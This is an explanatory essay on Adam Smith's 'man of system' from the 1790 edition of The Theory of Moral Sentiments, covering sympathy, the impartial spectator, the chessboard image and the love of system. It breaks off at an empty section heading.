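# Adam Smith's "man of system" and the planning of society

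## Who was Adam Smith, and how did he think people judge right and wrong?

Adam Smith (1723–1790) was a Scottish moral philosopher whose second book, *The Wealth of Nations* (1776, WN for short), made him famous as a founder of economics. The "man of system" appears in his first book, *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (TMS), in a passage he wrote for its last edition. This man is a political reformer who so admires his own ideal plan of government that he tries to impose all of it at once, and who moves people about like chess pieces without noticing that people move themselves. Many modern readers take the passage as a warning against planning an economy from above. AdamSmithWorks' *A Brief History of the Editions of TMS* (2020), for example, connects it with the "pretense of knowledge" that the economist F. A. Hayek attacked in the twentieth century. But Smith put the passage in a treatise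 on how people come to approve and disapprove of one another, and his complaint against the reformer draws on ideas from the rest of the book.

### Smith's life and his two books

Smith grew up in Kirkcaldy, a port in eastern Scotland, and entered Glasgow College at about thirteen. His teacher there, Francis Hutcheson, held that people make moral judgments more by feeling than by reasoning. David Hume, who took this view further, became Smith's closest friend. Smith taught at Glasgow from 1751, first logic and then moral philosophy, and published TMS in 1759. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Adam Smith*, he resigned in 1764 to tutor the Duke of Buccleuch and spent two years with him in France. There he met François Quesnay and the Physiocrats, economists who wanted free trade in grain. He then went home to finish WN, which he later described as a "very violent attack"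 on Britain's commercial system. He spent his last twelve years, from 1778, as a commissioner of customs in Edinburgh, helping to run part of that system.

Both books grew out of one course of lectures. John Millar, a pupil of Smith's who became professor of law at Glasgow, recalled that the course had four parts. The first covered natural theology, and the second covered ethics and became TMS. The third dealt with justice and the history of law, and the fourth with regulations meant to increase "the riches, the power, and the prosperity of a State", which became WN. At the end of TMS, Smith promised a book on law and government, but he never finished it, and he had most of his manuscripts burned before he died. Readers therefore have to piece together his theory of legislation from the two published books and students' notes from his lectures.

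Some nineteenth-century scholars thought the two books contradicted each other. They held that Smith explained conduct by sympathy in 1759, then fell under the influence of French thinkers and explained it by selfishness in 1776. D. D. Raphael and A. L. Macfie, the editors of the Glasgow edition of TMS, call this a pseudo-problem, and the evidence favours them. Student notes from 1762 to 1764, before Smith left for France, already contain a good deal of his economics. The scholars also confused how people judge conduct, which Smith explains by sympathy, with why they act, for which self-interest is one of several motives. TMS treats a proper care for one's own interest as a part of virtue.

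### Sympathy and the impartial spectator

In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments*, Smith uses "sympathy" to mean sharing any feeling, including joy and anger, though most people use the word to mean pity. Nobody can feel another person's sensations directly, so an onlooker can only imagine being in the other's situation, and then feels a weaker version of what he would feel there.

Suppose a man loudly laments some misfortune. His listeners imagine the same thing happening to them. If the grief they imagine roughly matches the grief they see, they think his reaction proper, and for Smith, approval consists in this match. If they think the loss would hardly have troubled them, they are shocked and call him weak. He dislikes this, so he has a reason to lower his voice, while they try harder to share his feelings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Adam Smith's Moral and Political Philosophy*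 puts this constant mutual adjustment at the centre of Smith's ethics because the virtues grow out of it, as the sufferer develops self-command and the onlookers develop humanity.

The same entry contrasts this with Hume's account, in which feelings pass from one person to the next almost by contagion. In Smith's version, sympathy can be mistaken, because it depends on how well the onlooker understands the other person's situation. We pity a man who has lost his reason even while he laughs and sings, because we imagine what we would feel in his place, which is nothing like what he feels. Smith thought a man knows his own pleasures and pains best, and that he "knows better how every thing is likely to affect" his family than how it will affect most other people.

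Smith's standard of right and wrong is the reaction of an onlooker who knows the circumstances and has no stake in them, whom he calls the impartial spectator. He sets this standard because actual onlookers often judge poorly. Friends take sides, and strangers do not know the facts. When we judge other people, the spectator can be any "indifferent by-stander", as Smith puts it in his discussion of reward and punishment. Judging oneself is harder and takes practice among other people. Smith argues that a person who grew up entirely alone could no more think about the beauty of his character than about the beauty of his face, because he would lack the mirror that other people's reactions provide. A person raised among others learns in time to judge himself without them present, dividing himself in two so that one half judges while the other acts. Conscience is this imagined judge, which Smith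 calls "the man within the breast".

Sir Gilbert Elliot, a friend who read the first edition, objected that if conscience reflects other people's attitudes, it is hard to see how it could ever be better than popular opinion. Smith answered in the second edition that we can imagine a spectator without the ignorance and bias of real onlookers. By 1790 he had grown more suspicious of popular opinion and distinguished the imagined spectator from real onlookers more sharply. Real onlookers appeal to our wish for praise, while the imagined spectator appeals to our wish to *deserve* praise, even if nobody ever gives it. This allows a conscientious person to hold out against a crowd, though he may still be wrong, since he has imagined the spectator himself.

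### Self-deceit

Smith saw that danger and gave it its own chapter, TMS III.4 (Part III, chapter 4). People examine their conduct both before and after they act, and Smith thinks they are apt to be most partial when impartiality matters most. Before the act, a man in the grip of passion who tries to see the matter as an outsider would gets only "instantaneous glimpses" before his own interest pulls him back. Afterwards the passion has cooled and he could judge fairly, but thinking badly of himself is so unpleasant that he looks away from whatever would count against him. Some people even deliberately work up their old anger again, and persist in an injustice because they are ashamed to admit that they committed it.

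Smith calls this habit "the source of half the disorders of human life". He also uses it as evidence against Hutcheson's view that people have a special moral sense, which perceives right and wrong much as the eye perceives colour. Smith says that if people had such a sense, they should judge themselves more accurately than they judge others, since their own passions lie nearest to it, but in fact they judge themselves less accurately.

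Smith's remedy is to follow general rules. We watch what other people do, feel disgust at some of it, hear everyone around us express the same disgust, and resolve never to do the same. A furious man who consulted only his anger might think his enemy's death a small compensation for a slight insult. But if he has long made it a rule to abstain from bloody revenge, he will hold back, or at least hesitate, when his judgment has failed. Smith insists that people respond to particular cases first and that the rules summarise those responses. He thought several eminent authors had got this backwards by writing as if people judged an action the way a court does, starting from the rule and then asking whether the case falls under it.

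### What a ruler may enforce

Self-deceit is most dangerous in a person who can compel others, and Smith has a doctrine about compulsion too. In TMS II.ii he separates justice from beneficence. Justice means leaving other people's persons, property and reputation unharmed. Beneficence means actively doing them good. (It is more than benevolence, which is only wishing them well. The Fraser Institute's *The Essential Adam Smith* (2022) adds that a beneficent act must really help and must cost the giver something.)

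Smith held that justice may be enforced but beneficence may not. Someone who breaks the rules of justice injures a definite person. The victim resents the injury, impartial onlookers share the resentment, and they approve of force to prevent or punish the act. Merely failing to be generous causes no injury to resent. Even when a man will not help his own former benefactor in need, and everyone rightly despises him, Smith thinks that forcing him to show gratitude would be "more improper than his neglecting" to show it. Beneficence, he writes, "is always free, it cannot be extorted by force". Justice requires little by comparison, and a man may often satisfy it "by sitting still and doing nothing".

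Smith's rule against compelling people to do good holds "among equals", but at TMS II.ii.1.8 he allows that a superior may go further. All civilised nations, he notes, oblige parents to maintain their children and children to maintain their parents. The magistrate must promote the prosperity of the commonwealth as well as keep the peace, and may "command mutual good offices to a certain degree". Smith even grants that when a sovereign commands something morally indifferent, people can be punished for not doing it, even though not doing it was blameless before the command. But he thinks no part of a lawgiver's work needs more "delicacy and reserve". Neglecting it altogether exposes a state to gross disorders, and pushing it too far destroys "all liberty, security, and justice".

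Smith gives no formula for how far the law may go. His examples offer some guidance, since they are duties whose neglect people already condemn, so the law adds a penalty to existing blame. A scheme that most of the population has never heard of, or dislikes, has no such support. The opening of the section on benevolence, which Smith wrote for the 1790 edition, sounds stricter. There he calls resentment for injustice the only motive that can justify "hurting or disturbing in any respect the happiness of our neighbour". The most likely way to reconcile the two passages is that the stricter one concerns what neighbours may do to each other and the other concerns what a government may do by law. Even on that reading, a ruler's good intentions give him no general right to use force.

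In the *Wealth of Nations*, Smith limits the state's role in the economy through what he calls the system of natural liberty. This is the order that remains once the state removes all special encouragements and restraints on particular trades, so that everyone who keeps the laws of justice may pursue his own interest in his own way. The sovereign keeps three duties: defence, the administration of justice, and certain public works and institutions that no private person could profitably maintain. He no longer has the duty of directing private industry, for which, Smith says, "no human wisdom or knowledge could ever be sufficient".

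### Three words that have changed their meaning

Smith calls his own preferred economic order a system, which shows that the word was not an insult. In eighteenth-century usage, a system was any set of parts or principles that formed a connected whole. Smith wrote admiringly of Newton's system, which explained a great range of facts by a single principle. He also used the word for a body of policy, such as the "mercantile system" of trade restrictions, and for a country's whole form of government. In the pages around the man of system, he writes of both the "system of government" under which people actually live and the "ideal system" that a party's leaders describe to their followers, so the reader has to tell from the context which one he means.

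In Smith's lectures, "police" meant the regulation of "cleanliness, security and cheapness or plenty", according to student notes that AdamSmithWorks publishes as *Of Police*. The term covered much of what governments now call economic policy. In the notes, Smith compares Paris, whose police regulations filled several volumes, with London, which had two or three simple rules. Hardly a night passed in Paris without a killing, while London, the larger city, had three or four a year. Smith blamed the killings on the crowds of servants whom the Paris nobility kept and then dismissed without a livelihood, not on the regulations. He thought commerce and manufactures prevented crime better than any regulation because they let ordinary people earn their own living.

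Smith used "constitution" to mean the way power is divided among the bodies that make up a state, rather than a written document. He explains at TMS VI.ii.2.8 that every state contains many "orders and societies", such as the nobility or the chartered towns, each with its own powers, privileges and immunities. The constitution changes whenever one of these bodies gains or loses power, so a king who strips a province of its privileges has altered the constitution even if no text records the change.

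### The date of the passage

Smith's discussion of constitutions and, a few paragraphs later, his portrait of the man of system belong to Part VI of TMS, which he added only in the sixth edition. He had substantially revised the first edition of 1759 in 1761, but the third, fourth and fifth editions, of 1767, 1774 and 1781, changed little. The sixth came out in May 1790, about two months before he died, and its preface says that Part VI "is altogether new". Writing to his publisher, Thomas Cadell, in 1788, Smith described his planned additions without mentioning Part VI, and in 1789 he told Cadell of "a compleat new sixth part".

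The man of system first appeared in the sixth edition, in 1790, so popular accounts that date it to 1759 are wrong by thirty-one years. The mistake is easy to make because modern reprints, such as the Online Library of Liberty's copy of the Glasgow edition, often give the year of the first edition above the text of the last. The phrase "sixth edition" can also mislead, since a Dublin printing of 1777 has it on the title page but reproduces the older text, in which Part VI is the history of moral philosophy that Smith later renumbered as Part VII.

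Smith's warning against the man of system dates from 1790, so it was not an early caution that he outgrew once he had a reform programme of his own. He had published *The Wealth of Nations* fourteen years earlier, and Raphael and Macfie describe the new material as the result of long reflection on public affairs and on history.

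## What does Smith say about the man of system?

In his 1789 letter to Cadell, quoted by AdamSmithWorks, Smith described the new Part VI as "a practical system of Morality". Much of it consists of portraits of good and bad characters. Shinohara's *'System' and 'the man of system' in Adam Smith* argues that the man of system should be read as one of these portraits, and as a study of the tension between theory and practice. Part VI begins with the prudent man, who looks after his health, fortune and reputation, "hates faction", and would rather leave public business to somebody else. Smith grants him only "a certain cold esteem". He saves his admiration for the great general, statesman or legislator, who joins prudence with courage, benevolence and "a sacred regard to the rules of justice". So in attacking the man of system, Smith is not advising good people to stay out of politics.

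The man of system appears in a chapter about which societies have the first claim on a person's help (TMS VI.ii.2). For most people the state is the largest society their conduct can much affect. Smith denies that people love their country merely as a portion of mankind. If they did, a British subject ought to put France's prosperity first, because France had perhaps three times as many inhabitants as Great Britain, but nobody would call him a good citizen for doing so. Smith supposes that nature directs each person's attention to the part of mankind within "the sphere both of his abilities and of his understanding". The argument that leads to the man of system begins at paragraph 7, where Smith turns to the smaller bodies inside the state.

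### The orders within a state

Smith thinks a person is more attached to his own order, such as the nobility or a chartered town, than to any other. His interest and vanity, and those of many of his friends, depend on its standing. He tries to extend its privileges and defends them against other orders. Smith thinks a constitution stays stable only while each order can defend its privileges.

Even the most partial member accepts that his order exists for the sake of the state, but he will often refuse to believe that the good of the state requires his own order to give up a power or an exemption. Smith says that this bias "may sometimes be unjust" but is useful because it "checks the spirit of innovation". The orders resist changes that are "fashionable and popular at the time", and the balance among them survives. Nobody has to care about the balance itself, since it results from each order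 protecting its own privileges. A critic could fairly answer that bad privileges survive in the same way. Smith admits that the bias can be unjust but does not weigh the injustice against the stability.

### Patriotism in quiet times and in times of faction

Smith says that love of country has two parts, "respect and reverence" for the established constitution and an earnest desire to make one's fellow citizens "as safe, respectable, and happy as we can". He says that someone who does not respect the laws is not a citizen at all, and that someone who respects them but does not care about the general welfare is a citizen, though "certainly not a good citizen".

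In quiet times both feelings lead to the same conduct, because supporting a government that keeps people safe and happy is the best way to keep them so. In times of "public discontent, faction, and disorder" they may lead to different conduct. Even a wise man may then think the constitution needs some alteration, if it appears "plainly unable to maintain the public tranquillity". A patriot has to decide whether to restore "the authority of the old system" or give way to "the more daring, but often dangerous spirit of innovation". Smith offers no rule for this decision, which he says may require the highest effort of political wisdom.

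Rasmussen (2025), in *Adam Smith and the Prudence of a Legislator*, concludes from these lines that Smith did not always oppose political innovation, and the text supports this. But the only failure Smith mentions here is a failure to keep the public peace. He does not say whether a peaceful but unjust government would give a wise man the same reason to want a change.

Smith next compares foreign war and civil faction, the two situations that offer the best opportunities to display public spirit. A victorious general pleases the whole nation, while a party leader is admired by perhaps half his fellow citizens and hated by the rest. Yet the leader of the winning party can do his country more good than any conqueror if he has enough authority over his own friends to make them behave with moderation, "which he frequently has not". With that authority, he may "re-establish and improve the constitution"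 and become "the greatest and noblest of all characters", the reformer and legislator of a great state, whose institutions keep the peace for generations. This praise comes only three paragraphs before the portrait of the man of system, so Smith cannot have thought that every ambitious reformer was a man of system.

### The party and its plan

Faction also brings out what Smith calls the spirit of system, an attraction to an orderly plan for its own sake. (He explains the pleasure people take in order and contrivance in Part IV of the same book.) In paragraph 15 he describes a party that begins with real sympathy for fellow citizens who suffer some hardship. The spirit of system then mixes with this sympathy. Smith says that it "always animates" the sympathy, and often inflames it "even to the madness of fanaticism". The love of a plan can therefore do good, by giving energy to a concern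 for others that might otherwise not lead to action.

According to Smith, the leaders of the discontented party offer a plan that they say will relieve the present distress and prevent its return "in all time coming". To do this, they propose to remake essential parts of a system of government that has perhaps given people "peace, security, and even glory" for centuries. Most of their followers become "intoxicated with the imaginary beauty" of the new system, though they have no experience of it and know it only from the leaders' speeches.

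Smith says that many party leaders, who may at first have wanted only power for themselves, become "the dupes of their own sophistry" and grow as eager for the plan as their most foolish followers. Others don't believe in it but dare not disappoint the party, so they act against their own conscience, as if they shared the delusion. Smith does not quite settle the proportions, since he says that "many" leaders come to believe in the plan but also that leaders "commonly" stay free of the fanaticism. The proportions don't affect his point that a party can behave fanatically even when its leaders do not share the delusion, because they are afraid of their followers.

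Such a party refuses every partial remedy and every compromise, and "by requiring too much frequently obtains nothing". The people whose suffering started the movement are then left without relief, though moderate measures might have removed much of their distress. After this account of reformers who fail, Smith describes a better kind of reformer in paragraph 16, and reformers with the power to carry out their plans in paragraphs 17 and 18.

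### The humane reformer, Plato's maxim and Solon

Before he introduces the man of system, Smith describes a man "whose public spirit is prompted altogether by humanity and benevolence". The word "altogether" distinguishes him from people whose public spirit is mixed with the spirit of system. This man respects the established powers and privileges of individuals, and still more those of the great orders. If he thinks some of them abusive, he tries to moderate them, since he often could not abolish them without great violence. He tries to overcome people's "rooted prejudices" by reason and persuasion, and if he fails, he does not turn to force but fits his arrangements to their habits. Where they will not accept a useful regulation, he tries to repair the harm caused by its absence.

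Smith's case for restraint does not depend on ordinary people knowing better than the reformer, although he thought that in many matters they did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds throughout his work an unusually strong trust in ordinary people's judgment and a wish to protect it from the "systems" of intellectuals. In paragraph 16, however, Smith calls the people's views prejudices, and his humane reformer gives way to them even where he believes they are mistaken.

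Smith says that this reformer will observe "the divine maxim of Plato", never to use violence against his country any more than against his parents. Smith took the maxim from a letter in *Letters of Marcus Tullius Cicero*, which the Roman statesman wrote to Lentulus, a former consul who had helped to bring him back from exile. Cicero says that a man should press a political dispute only as far as he can convince his fellow citizens, and should "never offer violence to parent or fatherland". He was explaining why he had stopped opposing Caesar, so he used the maxim partly to excuse yielding to powerful men. As Raphael and Macfie point out, Cicero did not call the maxim divine. He used a similar word in the same letter for a different saying of Plato's, that citizens usually resemble their leaders.

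Plato's own version is in the *Crito*, where Socrates is in prison awaiting execution. He imagines the laws of Athens telling him that a citizen must either persuade his country or obey it, and that using violence against it is even more impious than using violence against a parent. Plato uses the maxim to restrain a private man whom the state is about to kill, while Smith applies it to people who hold power or hope to win it. A private man who fails to persuade his country can still obey, but a legislator who fails has to do less than he wanted or nothing at all. Raphael and Macfie add that Smith had reported the comparison between rebelling against a government and rebelling against a father in his lectures, as a Tory argument for authority. In 1790 he used the same comparison against kings.

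The other model for the humane reformer is Solon, who gave Athens new laws early in the sixth century BC. When such a reformer "cannot establish the best system of laws", Smith writes, he will try to establish "the best that the people can bear". The story behind this is in Plutarch's *Life of Solon*. When asked whether he had given the Athenians the best laws, Solon replied, "The best they would receive." Plutarch's Solon also resembles Smith's in that he left tolerable arrangements alone, because he feared that if he threw the city into confusion he would be too weak to put it back together.

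But Plutarch also describes a harsher Solon than Smith does. He made no concessions to the powerful. He carried out the measures he thought people would accept by persuasion or submit to under compulsion, and he boasted of "combining both force and justice". His first law cancelled existing debts, though some ancient writers thought he only lowered the interest. Smith quotes Solon's modest reply but leaves out the compulsion. A reader who took Solon's whole career as the model would allow a reformer rather more latitude than Smith does.

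### The chessboard

The man of system, Smith writes, is "very wise in his own conceit", meaning in his own opinion. He is so in love with the beauty of his plan that he "cannot suffer the smallest deviation from any part of it". He tries to establish all of it, without regard to the "great interests" or "strong prejudices" that may oppose it. Smith doesn't say what the plan contains, and it may be a good one. The humane reformer must also have an idea of the best laws, since he can fall short of them. The two might even have the same idea, and on Smith's account they would then differ only in what they did when other people refused it.

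Smith writes that the man of system "seems to imagine" he can arrange the members of a great society as easily as a hand arranges the pieces on a chessboard. A chess piece has no "principle of motion", or source of movement, apart from the hand, so a player can move it without learning anything from it or needing its cooperation. But in human society, "every single piece has a principle of motion of its own". Smith does not define the phrase, but he has just mentioned interests and prejudices, so it must cover much more than the desire for money. It includes whatever makes a person act, such as habit, loyalty to an order, and religious belief.

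In this picture, a law is a second push that the legislature gives to somebody who is already moving. If the two pushes "coincide and act in the same direction", the game "will go on easily and harmoniously" and the society will probably be happy. If they are "opposite or different", it will go on "miserably", and the society will be in the highest degree of disorder. Smith calls each person's principle of motion "altogether different" from the one the legislature might choose for him. He must mean that the two have different sources, not that they always point in different directions, because he next considers the case in which they coincide.

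The legal duty of parents to maintain their children, which Smith mentions in Part II, agrees with what most parents already want to do. A story in Plutarch, which Smith does not use, shows people's aims conflicting with a law's purpose. Before Solon announced his cancellation of debts, he told three trusted friends that he would cancel debts and leave land alone. They at once borrowed large sums from the rich and bought estates, and after the decree they kept the estates and refused to repay the loans. Solon meant the law to relieve poor debtors, but his friends used it to enrich themselves. The public blamed him until people learned that he had been the first to give up the money owed to him.

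The chessboard image does not imply that a legislature should leave everyone alone, because the two principles can coincide. A legislator who understood the board would still make laws, but he would choose ones that suited the way people were already moving, or try to change their minds first, as the humane reformer does. Nor does the image show that a society without direction would run well. Smith describes only what happens when a legislature's push agrees or disagrees with people's own motions.

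The prediction of disorder is too strong if taken literally. Many of Smith's contemporaries smuggled goods to avoid customs duties, which Smith himself enforced as a customs commissioner, yet the country was not in the highest degree of disorder. It is more plausible that a society runs worse the more people a plan turns against it and the more it requires of them. This still counts against the man of system, because he wants to change everything at once and so provokes all the opposition together.

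Smith also leaves it unclear who the pieces are. "Every single piece" suggests individuals, but the chapter has been about orders and societies, and "the different members of a great society" could refer to these. Both readings fit the argument, though they give the reformer different opponents. A nobility or a province can organise and bargain with him, while scattered individuals can only evade the law or ignore it. Smith does not mention trade, prices or production in these paragraphs. The plan is a "plan of government", and people who apply the image to economic planning are extending it, though he would probably not have objected.

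### The arrogance of princes

Smith begins paragraph 18 by conceding that "some general, and even systematical, idea" of perfect policy and law may be necessary "for directing the views of the statesman". He condemns insisting on everything that the idea requires, "all at once, and in spite of all opposition". His criticism does not apply to a statesman who pursues a complete plan slowly and drops the parts that people will not accept. Smith also allows exceptions, since he says only that such insistence "must often be" the highest degree of arrogance. Rasmussen goes slightly further than the text when he writes that Smith's wise reformer "will not strive for perfection". The reformer may keep perfection in view, and he establishes the best laws where he can.

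Smith calls the conduct arrogant because the man of system tries "to erect his own judgment into the supreme standard of right and wrong". Elsewhere in the book that standard is the impartial spectator, who has no stake in the case, whereas the man of system has a large stake because he loves his own plan. He thinks that his fellow citizens "should accommodate themselves to him and not he to them". In ordinary sympathy, by contrast, the sufferer and the onlookers adjust to each other.

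In the next chapter, Smith writes that caring for the universe's happiness is "the business of God and not of man". Human beings have a humbler task, suited to "the narrowness of [their] comprehension". He compares a wise man's acceptance of misfortune to the cheerfulness of good soldiers who sacrifice "their own little systems" for a general they trust. So Smith did not object to a single mind directing a whole if that mind was perfectly wise and good, but he did not think any human mind was.

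Smith writes that "of all political speculators, sovereign princes are by far the most dangerous", because this arrogance is "perfectly familiar" to them and they never doubt that their judgment is superior. He names no king, and scholars disagree about which ones he had in mind. When royal reformers study their country's constitution, Smith says, the worst fault they usually find is that it sometimes obstructs their will. They "consider the state as made for themselves, not themselves for the state", so they set out to reduce the authority of the nobility and take away the privileges of cities and provinces, until the greatest subjects are as helpless against them as the weakest.

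These are the same bodies whose stubborn attachment to their privileges "checks the spirit of innovation" in paragraph 10. Once a prince has broken them, nobody is left who can stop his next reform or make him correct a bad one. Smith blames the prince's arrogance and says little about his power, but the power must matter too. A party leader has to win followers and defeat opponents before he can do anything, and often achieves nothing, while a prince can simply start. The prince's motive is also different. The man of system in paragraph 17 is in love with a plan, but the prince, as Smith describes him, mostly wants obstacles out of his way, and he may use talk of reform as a reason to remove them.

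### The argument in steps

With the unstated assumptions filled in, Smith's reasoning runs roughly as follows.

1. Every member of a society has a principle of motion of his own, which no legislature gave him.
2. Where people's own principles agree with what the law requires, the society will probably be happy. Where they differ or conflict, it becomes disorderly.
3. A complete ideal plan of government will require many people to act against their interests, habits or prejudices.
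4. A reformer who meets this resistance can persuade people, change the plan to suit them, or force them.
5. The man of system will not change any part of the plan, and he will not wait to persuade people, because he wants the whole of it at once.
6. He must therefore use force, which leaves people's own principles opposed to the law and so produces disorder.
7. Force against one's country is also wrong in itself, and a man who uses it for the sake of his own plan makes his own judgment the supreme standard of right and wrong.
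8. Therefore a statesman should not insist on establishing a whole ideal plan at once and against all opposition, even if the plan would work well among people who accepted it.

Smith does not argue for his claim that a complete plan will go against the wishes of so many people. He may have thought it obvious, since the plan comes from one man's idea of perfection and the habits it would disrupt have developed over centuries. A plan drawn up after long consultation, or already tried on a small scale, might avoid much of the trouble. But a designer who consulted people and changed his plan to suit them would no longer be behaving like a man of system.

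The claim that force produces disorder is also open to doubt. Smith says that the humane reformer often cannot abolish an abuse "without great violence", which implies that somebody could abolish it with great violence. A prince who had crushed every order in the state might meet very little open resistance, and his country might look calm. The prediction of disorder would then be a weak objection to his rule, and critics would have to object instead to the wrong he had done and to his arrogance in doing it.

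Smith also leaves it unclear how strictly he means the ban on force. In his wording, Plato's maxim is "never" to use it. Yet he allows that a wise patriot may sometimes have to give way to a daring and dangerous innovation, and he presents as a model a lawgiver who was proud of having used force. He does not say how bad an abuse must be, or how long a reformer must try persuasion, before compulsion becomes legitimate.

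## Why do well-meaning people fall in love with a plan?

In Part VI, both the party's followers and the man of system fall for the beauty of a plan, but Smith does not explain there why anyone would find a plan of government beautiful. He had explained this thirty-one years earlier, in the first edition of TMS, in a short Part IV about usefulness and beauty. Most of the examples in Part IV are not political.

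### The watch and the chairs

Smith says everyone agreed that useful things please us. A house gives pleasure by being convenient, just as it does by having windows that match. Hume had explained this by saying that a useful object keeps reminding its owner of the comfort it will bring him, and that onlookers share his pleasure by sympathy. Smith thought Hume had missed that people often care more about how well a thing suits its purpose than about the purpose itself, and he believed he was the first to notice this.

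Smith describes a man who comes into his room and finds all the chairs in the middle of the floor. The man is angry with his servant and may even set the chairs against the wall himself. The only advantage of the new arrangement is a clear floor, and he takes more trouble to get it than the chairs could have caused him where they were. Then he probably sits down on one of them. Smith concludes that the man wanted the arrangement more than the convenience, although convenience is the arrangement's only merit.

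Smith describes a man who is particular about watches. His watch loses more than two minutes a day, so he sells it for perhaps two guineas and pays fifty for one that loses no more than a minute in a fortnight. Yet he is not always more punctual than other people, or more anxious to know the time. Smith writes that the man is interested in "the perfection of the machine".

Smith explains ambition in the same way. A poor man's son admires the palaces, carriages and servants of the rich and imagines how much trouble they would save him. To get them, he puts up with more fatigue in the first month than he would have suffered in a lifetime without them. In old age he discovers that wealth and greatness are "mere trinkets of frivolous utility". Smith thinks anyone who is ill or in low spirits will see this, but that people in good health confuse the small satisfaction wealth gives with "the regular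 and harmonious movement of the system" that produces it.

Smith approved of the confusion. "It is well that nature imposes upon us in this manner", he writes, because the deception keeps people working, and their work has cleared forests and founded cities. A rich landlord can eat no more than a peasant, so he has to share his harvest with the people who prepare his food, look after his palace and make his trinkets. Smith says "an invisible hand" leads the rich to distribute the necessities of life almost as equally as if everyone had owned the same amount of land. That claim is hard to believe, but his account of people's motives does not depend on it.

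In all these examples, the person who overvalues the contrivance also bears the loss. The watch-lover spends his own fifty guineas, and the ambitious man gives up his own peace of mind. Smith does not remark on this, but it matters when he turns to politics, where one person can admire the contrivance while others bear the loss.

### Roads, linen and the tsar

At TMS IV.1.11 Smith argues that the same love of system often leads people to support institutions that serve the public. A public-spirited man who wants the high roads mended does not usually act out of fellow-feeling with carriers and waggoners. A legislature that offers premiums to encourage linen manufacture seldom acts out of sympathy with those who wear linen, and still less with the manufacturers. People enjoy contemplating the improvement of trade and of "police" as a grand object, and "the wheels of the political machine"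 seem to turn more easily because of such improvements.

Smith also says how to judge such a machine. A constitution has value only so far as it promotes the happiness of the people who live under it, which is its "sole use and end". But he says that people sometimes seem to value the means above the end, from "a certain spirit of system". They want to help their fellow creatures more in order "to perfect and improve a certain beautiful and orderly system" than because they feel what those people suffer or enjoy. Both the phrase "spirit of system" and the idea that this spirit can make people forget whom a plan is for come from Part IV.

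If zeal for the public can come from love of system, a person may have plenty of it and little feeling for others. Smith's example is the Russian tsar Peter the Great, "the celebrated legislator of Muscovy". Nobody, he says, had less humanity or more public spirit. James I of Great Britain, by contrast, was "social and well-natured" but had hardly any passion for the glory or the interest of his country. The humane reformer Smith describes in 1790 has both Peter's public spirit and James's good nature.

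Smith describes another source of public spirit in the next chapter, where a young officer risks his life to win a little territory for his king. The officer values his own life far more than a whole new kingdom, but he looks at the matter as his nation would and acts on that view. Smith calls this heroism because the officer has to overcome the strongest of natural inclinations. Admiring a well-made plan requires no such effort, which may be why Smith recommends the love of system for its results but does not count it as a virtue.

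Smith also explained how to use this love of system to persuade people. If a man cares nothing for his country, it will often do no good to tell him that the subjects of a well-governed state have better food, clothing and houses. Smith advised describing the whole system that produces these advantages, how its parts depend on one another, what prevents its introduction at home, and how to remove the obstructions so that the wheels of government turn "without grating upon one another". He thought hardly anyone could listen to this without feeling some public spirit, at least for the moment. He therefore considered good political writing the most useful of all works of speculation, and thought even the worst did some good by rousing "the public passions of men".

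### The machine as a way to understand society

Smith himself compared society to a machine. In Part VII, he writes that human society, viewed "in a certain abstract and philosophical light", resembles "an immense machine" whose regular movements have a thousand agreeable effects. He compares virtue to the polish on its wheels and vice to the rust that makes them grate. The passage was already in the first edition of 1759.

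Smith thought of theories as machines too. His history of astronomy, in the posthumous collection *Essays*, defines a system as "an imaginary machine invented to connect together in the fancy" movements that already take place in reality, a passage the political theorist Michael Frazer quotes in *Seduced by System*. People want such machines because unexplained events make them uneasy, but a good theory also gives a pleasure of its own, much as a good watch does. Smith wrote that Copernicus's astronomy caused more wonder than the strangest of the appearances it was meant to explain, and that people loved it more for that.

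In astronomy the love of system does little harm, because the planets move the same way however anyone describes them. If a planet turns up in the wrong place, the astronomer has to change his theory. A plan of government is also an imaginary machine, but it connects movements that people have not yet made. When people don't make them, the planner can change the plan, but the man of system tries to change the people instead. Frazer similarly writes that a moral philosopher "can never remain wholly satisfied" until the society he has imagined exists. This is too strong as a general rule, since Smith had a system of his own and, as Frazer himself notes, thought it absurd to expect that Britain would ever have complete freedom of trade.

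Smith thought that comparing society to a machine could explain much about how it works, but not why people approve of virtue. Hobbes and his followers held that people approve of virtue because it benefits society. Smith says readers find this view so new and grand that they seldom ask how it could be the reason they had always approved of virtuous people, if it had never occurred to them before. He made a similar objection to Hume, who thought people approve of virtue because it is useful. On that theory, we would praise a man for the same reason that we "commend a chest of drawers".

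In Smith's account, moral approval depends on sharing the motives of the person who acts and the gratitude of the people he helps. Smith notes that we can't sympathize with a machine in either way, so someone who sees society only as a machine seems to have set aside the feelings that would help him notice when he was wronging a person. Smith comes close to saying this in Part IV. When a philosopher thinks about cruelty or humanity in general, he says, the qualities that normally stir our feelings "seem in a great measure to disappear", and the effects on society stand out instead. The wrong is obvious only "in particular instances". A philosopher who thinks this way may end up with a mistaken theory of morals, and a legislator may approve a law without picturing anyone it will hurt.

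### "A sort of political mechanics"

Smith objected to one political use of the comparison before he published either of his books. In 1755 he wrote a short paper listing opinions he wanted to establish as his own. Only part of it survives, quoted in the philosopher Dugald Stewart's biography of Smith. There Smith complains that statesmen and projectors (promoters of ambitious schemes) generally treat man as the material of "a sort of political mechanics".

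Smith's editors, Raphael and Macfie, report that the list included many of the most important opinions in the *Wealth of Nations*. Smith added that he had taught "a great part" of them since his first winter in Glasgow, and had lectured on them in Edinburgh before that. So he may have been making the complaint around 1750, though he does not say which opinions were that old.

The complaint is compatible with the praise of the political machine that Smith published four years later, because the wheels in the two comparisons are different. In Part IV, roads, trades and regulations make the machine run better, and the machine is supposed to make people happy. The statesmen of the 1755 paper use the people themselves as parts. But people, unlike wheels, have purposes of their own, and on Smith's view the machine exists for their sake. He makes the same objection with the chessboard of 1790, since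 chess pieces, like wheels, have no "principle of motion" of their own.

A planner who thinks of people as parts of a machine will tend to treat their resistance as friction to be reduced. But people may be resisting because the plan is hurting them, in which case their resistance is his best evidence that something is wrong. He is also likely to judge the plan by how smoothly it runs, whereas Smith would judge it by whether the people who live under it are happy.

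The comparison does good as a spur to public spirit on certain conditions. The waggoner benefits from the mended road even if its promoter never thought about him, because the waggoner already wanted a better road and the plan asks little of him. If the road had to run through a village, the promoter's motive would matter a great deal, since a man who cared only about the road might never find out what the villagers stood to lose.

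### From 1759 to 1790

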